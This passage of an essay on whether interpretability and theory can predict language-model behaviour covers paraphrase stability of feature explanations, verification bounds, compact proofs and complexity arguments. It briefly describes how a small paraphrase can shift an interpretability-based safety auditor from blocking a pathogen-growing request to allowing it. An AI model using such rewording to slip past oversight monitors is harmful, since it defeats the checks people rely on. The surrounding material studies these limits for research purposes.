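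This advice is easy to follow and would have exposed the perfect matches in random language models. It might not have exposed the spurious carry in Llama, because a random network can't add. The paper acknowledges that ruling out a random network is a weak test. It also warns pragmatists that a tool's success on a practical task can be a false finding if nobody compares the tool with a suitable alternative.

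### What one synonym changes

An explanation should also hold when the input is reworded without changing its meaning. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) tested this on replacement networks for models from five families. In the paper's illustration, the leading features for one sentence concern growing a pathogen, so a safety auditor would block the request. After a small paraphrase, they concern workplace culture, and the auditor would let the request through.

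They compared the 20 most active features before and after each change by dividing the number of features in both lists by the number in either. If the lists share 10 features, the overlap is 10/30, or 0.33. These are the averages across layers when they replaced one word with a synonym, and when a language model rewrote the sentence:

| Model | Sparse autoencoder: one synonym | Sparse autoencoder: rewritten | Transcoder: one synonym | Transcoder: rewritten |
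|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0.49 | 0.20 | not tested | not tested |

An overlap of 0.79 means that about 18 of the 20 leading features stayed the same, and 0.37 means that about 11 did. Swapping in one synonym therefore changed between two and nine of them on average.

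Some of this change may accurately reflect the model. Substituting a single synonym also changed GPT-2's most likely next token in 21% of cases, and a faithful explanation should show that sensitivity to wording. Dictionary synonyms also don't always fit the context. But the 21% is a problem for someone who predicts GPT-2's next token from the meaning of a sentence, even if the explanations are perfect.

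Stability alone is also not enough, because a replacement network that always showed the same 20 features would have a perfect overlap of 1. Ladner and Althoff therefore looked for a guaranteed limit on how much a replacement network can differ from the original across all combinations of synonyms. Testing the combinations one by one is impractical, since a ten-word sentence with five options per word has almost 10 million versions.

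Ladner and Althoff used reachability analysis, which calculates with whole sets of inputs at once. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(x), its replacement computes 0.9 × ReLU(x), and x can be anything from −1 to 2. The difference is 0.1 × ReLU(x), so it lies between 0 and 0.2, and one short calculation covers infinitely many inputs. If we instead bound the two outputs separately, we get 0 to 2 for the neuron and 0 to 1.8 for its replacement, and subtracting these ranges gives a difference between −1.8 and 2. This range is valid but too wide to be useful, because it allows the neuron and its replacement to have different inputs. Ladner and Althoff therefore joined each part of the model to its replacement in one combined network, so that the calculation would account for their shared input.

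A search for bad inputs gives a lower bound on the largest difference, and the reachability calculation gives an upper bound. For GPT-2, both bounds rose in later layers, so the replacement networks do become less faithful there, and the rise in the upper bound is not only due to loose calculations. Ladner and Althoff then retrained a sparse autoencoder for the sixth layer to reduce the upper bound, which fell by about 90%.

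Even after this, they could guarantee only that two or three of the 20 leading features would survive every change of synonyms. They think GPT-2's own sensitivity is a likely reason. The guarantee also covers only one layer at a time. They built each layer's set of possible activations from examples and have not yet shown that it contains every activation the earlier layers can produce. For the sixth layer, the set would have to be about five times larger to do so. Even a faithful replacement network may lack a feature for the danger an auditor is looking for.

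Hadad and colleagues obtained similar guarantees for circuits in image classifiers. They connected the full network and the circuit to the same input and used a verification program to prove that the two outputs could not differ by more than a set amount for any input in a region around each image. Circuits checked only on samples stopped matching the network after even tiny changes to the image.

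### Shorter proofs from better explanations

If researchers understand a network, they should be able to prove something about its performance without running it on every input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) developed this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, with funding from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). They trained 151 tiny transformers to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest, then tried to prove a lower bound on each transformer's accuracy.

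There are about 17 million possible lists, so we can prove the network's exact accuracy by running it on all of them. A shorter proof has to use the network's method, which is simple in this case. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. If the largest number is 45 and the next is 40, the 45 receives almost 500 times as much attention. The network then copies the number that receives the most attention.

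The copied information is a weighted average, so a mixture of wrong numbers can do no more harm than the most harmful one repeated. Take the list 7, 40, 25, 12. If the network outputs 40 for every list that ends in 12 and contains only 40, 12 and 7, and for every such list that contains only 40, 12 and 25, it must also output 40 here. The proof therefore only has to check lists with at most three different numbers. Going further, one can group the numbers that are well below the largest and assume the worst about each group:

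| Proof | Operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check lists with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group the much smaller numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |

Shorter proofs give weaker guarantees because any list for which they cannot rule out failure counts as a failure. The avoidable part of this loss comes from using the worst case for each of two related quantities, even when the two worst cases cannot occur together, as can happen in a careless reachability calculation. Keeping related terms together raised the guarantee of the shortest proof in the table from 34.9% to 70.2%.

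Gross and colleagues tried 102 ways of constructing a proof. Proofs that used more knowledge of the mechanism tended to be shorter. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee tended to be stronger when the network fitted the explanation more closely. Researchers can therefore use compact proofs to grade explanations, much as ARC's surprise accounting grades them in bits. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs because they reward accuracy and simplicity together and work for mechanistic explanations from any source.

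Such a proof predicts average performance over an exactly defined set of inputs. At this level of tightness, it provides little information about rare events, because a guarantee of 95.3% is compatible with a disaster in one case out of 22.

The main obstacle to larger networks is what Gross and colleagues call structureless error. Once they had described the pattern in the attention scores, the remainder was small and looked like noise. But several tables of weights produce these scores together, and each table has its own remainder. Unless we know how the remainders combine, a proof must cover the worst case, in which they all add up. A thousand errors of 0.02 could then total 20, although independent errors would largely cancel. In the transformers, this made the limit on the error orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the guarantee was useless. Gross and colleagues suspect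 that there is often no short explanation of why such noise stays small. As one alternative, they suggest estimating what typically happens instead of proving worst-case limits, which is the approach ARC has since taken.

Later work extended the proofs to other small networks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) used them to compare explanations of networks trained on an algebraic task. A new explanation gave shorter proofs and stronger guarantees than earlier ones, and for a substantial fraction of the networks the guaranteed accuracy was close to the true accuracy. Gross and colleagues had studied transformers without MLPs, so *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) aimed to bound an MLP's outputs in time proportional to its number of weights, instead of running it on every input.

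People had to write all these proofs by hand for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to automate them using a crosscoder, a replacement network that reconstructs the activations of many layers from a single set of features. The proof limits the error one layer at a time:

error after layer l ≤ K × (error after layer l − 1) + new error in layer l.

K is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference in its input. If K were 2 in every layer, an error in the first layer could grow to 128 times its size over the next seven layers. For the small story-writing models in the study, the resulting guarantee was meaningful within a single MLP layer but useless for a whole model.

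Much of the new error comes from features that act on the same neuron at once, because the proof considers features one at a time. The researchers therefore trained crosscoders with a penalty on such overlaps. In one layer of a model with 33 million weights, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved 63% of the crosscoder's performance with the penalty and 10% without it. The penalty makes the features easier to reason about separately, but it has not yet produced a meaningful guarantee for the whole model.

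## Arguments that no theory could deliver prediction

Proofs do not yet give a useful guarantee for a whole language model, and some critics think no theory ever will. Most of their arguments concern exact prediction, meaning a forecast that is correct for every input. But a theory only has to forecast better than testing does to be useful, and a sound argument against exact prediction may not rule that out.

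### Questions about every possible input

Safety engineers would like to prove that no input in a given range makes a network produce a certain output. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that such questions are NP-complete for networks of ReLU neurons. Most computer scientists believe that no method can solve NP-complete problems quickly in every case.

The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. A puzzle might have 50 conditions such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to find out whether all 50 can hold at once. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, one ReLU neuron is enough to check this condition:

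1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c)).

The result is 0 if a and b are 0 and c is 1, and 1 otherwise. A network that adds the results for all the conditions can output 50 only if the puzzle has a solution. (Katz and colleagues added further neurons to handle inputs between 0 and 1.) A fast way to tell whether any given network can produce a given output would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

The usual reply is that engineers need answers about particular networks, and these may be much easier to get than answers in the worst case. Katz and colleagues tested their method on 45 networks from an early prototype of a collision-avoidance system for drones, each with 300 ReLU neurons. Each neuron is either active or at zero, which gives about 10⁹⁰ combinations per network, but the method could ignore many of the neurons. They used it to prove, for example, that the networks never report "clear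 of conflict" when another aircraft is close enough and on a collision course.

This is encouraging, but the largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million MLP neurons. Nguyen notes that formal verification is still hard to scale to modern networks and mostly works where people can state precisely what counts as correct.

An approximate answer can also be enough. Suppose a puzzle has 100 variables and exactly one solution, so the matching network reaches its highest output on one of 2¹⁰⁰ inputs. It may be very hard to determine that this input exists, but a few thousand random inputs are enough to show that such outputs are rare. Hardness is therefore a serious obstacle to proving that something never happens, but it does not prevent forecasts of average performance. It is less of a problem for ARC's mechanistic estimates, because they only have to be as accurate as a given number of samples.

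Approximation does not always help. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied the search for circuits in MLPs. One of their problems is to find a set of at most u neurons that gives the same output as the whole network on one input. This problem is NP-hard, and it remains hard when the network has only a few layers. For many such problems, they also proved that, under standard assumptions, no fast method can guarantee even a nearly optimal answer. They justify analyzing worst cases by arguing that researchers know too little about trained networks to say which cases are easy.

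Adolfi and colleagues show that it is still tractable to find circuits that meet a weaker requirement, which they call quasi-minimal. Researchers could remove neurons one at a time until the output changes, then put the last one back. The remaining circuit gives the original output and contains at least one neuron it cannot do without, although many of the others may be unnecessary. A circuit with many unnecessary neurons is a poor explanation, but it may be enough for someone who wants to know which neuron to disable.

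### Programs that no algorithm can judge

A stronger claim is that some questions about language models cannot be answered by any general method, however slow. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will ever finish. Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, showed that this result applies to existing language models if their text can grow without limit.

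A simple system of 1,857 rules can simulate any computer program. Each rule reads two symbols and writes one or two new ones at the end of the text. An automated search found a prompt that made a version of the open model Llama 4 follow every rule correctly at temperature zero. The model could therefore run any program by applying the rules repeatedly, so no algorithm can decide for every input whether it will ever stop.

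Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, uses a related result, Rice's theorem. The theorem is that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. He concludes that no algorithm can certify that a general AI system will remain safe after it rewrites itself.

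Both results concern a single method that has to work for every program, so they do not show that any particular program is unpredictable. A laptop can also run any program, yet programmers can prove that a particular sorting program on it always sorts correctly. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that one fixed, finite system can in principle be checked at a given moment, although the check may take too long to be practical. He describes a 2025 proposal by Melo and colleagues to build only systems that are certain to halt, and objects that a self-modifying system would need a new check after every change. That is a real burden, but a company that releases a new model every few months could repeat the check for each release.

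Universality, the ability to run any program, also reveals little about ordinary use. Lewandowski and colleagues found that networks with random weights have this ability if a trained encoder and decoder translate the symbols. It therefore does not depend on training the network's own weights, and we cannot use it to predict how a trained model will answer a nurse's question. Real services also limit the length of a conversation, so every run ends.

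### Computational irreducibility

A process is computationally irreducible if the fastest way to find its result is to carry out every step. In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, Wolfram argues that successful training tends to produce such processes, and that there will therefore be no general science of machine learning.

Wolfram's evidence comes from cellular automata, which are rows of cells that change colour according to the colours of their neighbours. In one experiment, every position in a grid used one of two rules, and he wanted a pattern that started from one black cell and died out after exactly 50 steps. He switched rules at random positions and kept each change that did not make the result worse. A person can solve this by using the second rule at a single well-chosen position. The random search usually found complicated arrangements, and he could not identify a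 mechanism that made them work. He compares machine learning to building a wall from whatever stones are lying around. He thinks that if we allowed only solutions people can understand, we would lose most of what makes machine learning powerful.

The experiment shows that a blind search can miss a simple solution, but it does not prove that the solutions it found are irreducible. Language models also contain some mechanisms that people can describe, such as Haiku's two paths for addition. And if a model's answer to a question is irreducible, no one can find that answer with less work than running the model, but it may still be possible to check whether the answer is right, as Huang and colleagues did by running Llama more times.

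A more general reply is that large-scale quantities can follow simple laws even when the details do not. Nobody can track every molecule in a gas, but its temperature and pressure are easy to predict. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld tested this idea on the 256 simplest cellular automata, which include some of Wolfram's main examples of complex behaviour.

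One of these cellular automata, rule 146, produces patterns that look random. A cell becomes black if it and both its neighbours were black, or if one neighbour was the only black cell of the three. Three adjacent cells can therefore all be black only if a run of five was black one step earlier, and a run of nine three steps earlier. Suppose we divide the row into groups of three and mark the groups that are entirely black. Three steps later, a group is marked only if it and both neighbouring groups were marked before. A stretch of 20 marked groups loses one at each end every three steps, so it disappears after 30 steps. We can work this out without simulating the steps, although we still cannot tell what the other cells will do.

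Israeli and Goldenfeld found simplified descriptions of this general kind for 240 of the 256 automata, though not all of these were easy to predict. They could not find one for the other 16, and did not know whether more computing power would have helped. Nobody had proved that rule 146 is irreducible. For rule 110, the only one of the 256 known to be irreducible, the predictable description they found was trivial: it captures only the fact that a certain pattern of five cells never appears after the start.

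Wolfram accepts that irreducible systems always have some predictable aspects, and mentions smooth training curves as a likely example, but he questions whether these aspects will be the ones people care about. In economics, some are. Unemployment and interest rates help to predict recessions, though imperfectly, without anyone tracking each person (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025, *Large Language Models and Emergence*). Pretraining loss is less encouraging, because nobody can derive particular abilities from it. The carry potential in Qwen3-4B is more encouraging, since a single number per digit predicted fairly well how often the model's sums were wrong. Irreducibility does not rule out more quantities like this, but it gives no reason to expect one for every behaviour.

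### Too much content for a short explanation

Hendrycks and Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that any explanation short enough for a person to work with must leave out a great deal of what an advanced model does. The model's weights fill terabytes, while a person can work with an explanation of perhaps a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they argue, engineers could probably build a far smaller model that does the same. They expect the omissions to be mostly unusual cases, where many of the risks are.

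Skeptics also cite a 2023 study in which DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, that handled one task. Those parts did worse when the format of the task changed slightly, so the researchers' explanation of how the model did the task was incomplete.

The argument is convincing that nobody could learn everything a model will do by reading a short account of it. Predicting which facts about thousands of obscure villages a model will get right requires a record of what it has learned about each village. But a theory can be short even if it needs a lot of data. Weather forecasters apply a few equations to an enormous number of measurements, which nobody has to hold in mind. A theory of language models could use the weights as forecasters use measurements. ARC already assumes that its explanations will be about as long as the network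 and that only a computer will use them.

Simon and colleagues plan to leave out most of the detail. They think researchers need both a theory of networks and a theory of data, while some critics want only a theory of data. Very different kinds of data share some structure. In many languages, for example, word frequencies follow the same type of power law. Models often seem to learn from a small number of such statistics, and if researchers could identify them, a theory might not need to describe every text. The paper still lists a theory of natural data as an open problem.

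They reply to critics who care only about high-level behaviour that researchers will probably need every level of study, from the physics of networks to their psychology. Low-level research can still help, much as the discovery of atoms helped researchers in other sciences ask better questions. Nguyen cautions that researchers in mature sciences usually know which level a question belongs to, but in deep learning it is often unclear whether a behaviour comes from single neurons, the interaction of layers, the training process or the data. A theory at one level could therefore miss the cause.

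Hendrycks and Hiscott argue against full reverse engineering, not against prediction in general. They recommend starting with patterns of activity across many neurons, and think that studying complex systems at a higher level is often enough to predict them. But their argument raises a problem for their own approach, because a high-level description leaves out unusual cases too.

### People, tools and other agents

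Suppose a bank's assistant can send emails, search records and pass requests to other AI agents. Even a perfect theory of its network would not predict what it will do next month, because that depends on how customers, software and other agents respond. The probability of a whole sequence of events is a product over all its steps:

P(sequence) = product of P(action | history) × P(response | history, action).

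The network determines the first factor in each step, and the rest of the world determines the second. Nguyen expects this to make agents harder to understand than chatbots, because the complexity of their behaviour adds to that of the network. But the outside world can also make a system more predictable. An assistant that passes sums to a calculator no longer makes carrying errors, although it can still enter the wrong numbers.

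The argument rules out unconditional forecasts from the network alone. Conditional ones survive:

| Prediction target | What a theory of the network could provide | What it would still need from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Average performance | The average for a described set of inputs | How common each kind of input will be |
| Result on one input | The probability of each answer | The input itself, including replies from tools |
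| Chance of a rare event | A limit that holds for every history | Nothing, if the event is an action by the model |
| Behaviour on a new kind of input | What the model would do with it | Whether and when such inputs will arrive |
| Effect of further training | The change caused by given data | Which data people will use |

The limit on rare events would be especially valuable. Suppose a theory showed that, whatever has happened so far, the probability that the assistant deletes a customer's account in its next action is at most one in a billion. Over 1,000 actions, the probability that it ever deletes an account would then be at most one in a million, however customers or other agents behaved. The proofs about collision avoidance similarly cover every position in a range without predicting where the other aircraft will fly. But hardness makes a limit that holds for every history difficult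 to prove.

A weaker limit that covers only familiar histories would require a definition of "familiar". Nguyen points out that no generally reliable definition exists, and that current theory often cannot predict when a network will generalise. He makes an exception for scaling laws and for theories of very wide networks, whose predictions have held well beyond the cases first studied. The theorems about longer inputs, for example, guarantee success once the training inputs are long enough, but often cannot specify that length. Simon and colleagues want their theory to include the limits of where it applies, as theories in physics do. Until it can, a bank might rely on a forecast after its customers' letters have changed too much for the forecast to hold.

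### A theory that comes too late

Some sceptics say that researchers have looked for a theory of deep learning for decades and would have found one by now if it existed. Simon and colleagues reply that the successes of deep learning are recent, that some of the regularities worth explaining appeared only in the last few years, and that far more people from different fields now work on the problem. They add that major sciences have usually taken several decades to develop. They expect a theory of large language models to take a long time, but theories of smaller parts, such as how to set the learning rate, are useful before anyone can explain a whole model.

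This is a good answer to the claim that a theory is impossible, but a weaker one to the worry that it will come too late. Simon and colleagues hope to solve their ten open problems within a decade, while Google DeepMind's interpretability team thought in December 2025 that human-level AI could plausibly arrive in two to five years. Models also keep changing. Nguyen observes that AI researchers create the systems they study, so each new generation brings new behaviour to explain. A theory of today's models would apply to later designs only if they develop similar internals.

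Another objection is that AI will work out the theory before people do. Simon and colleagues think AI working alone is unlikely to suddenly solve the problem, and expect breakthroughs to come from scientists working with AI. The division of labour is already shifting towards AI, since an internal OpenAI model disproved one of ARC's conjectures. But a theory found by AI could still make prediction possible, so this is only an objection to people spending years on the work.

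Simon and colleagues also argue that people will need a theory they can understand to oversee AI systems, unless they trust those systems to police themselves. People could test a theory they do not understand by comparing its forecasts with what models then do, and this would work well for common behaviour. For very rare failures, they would need either a proof they could check or enough understanding to judge the theory's assumptions.
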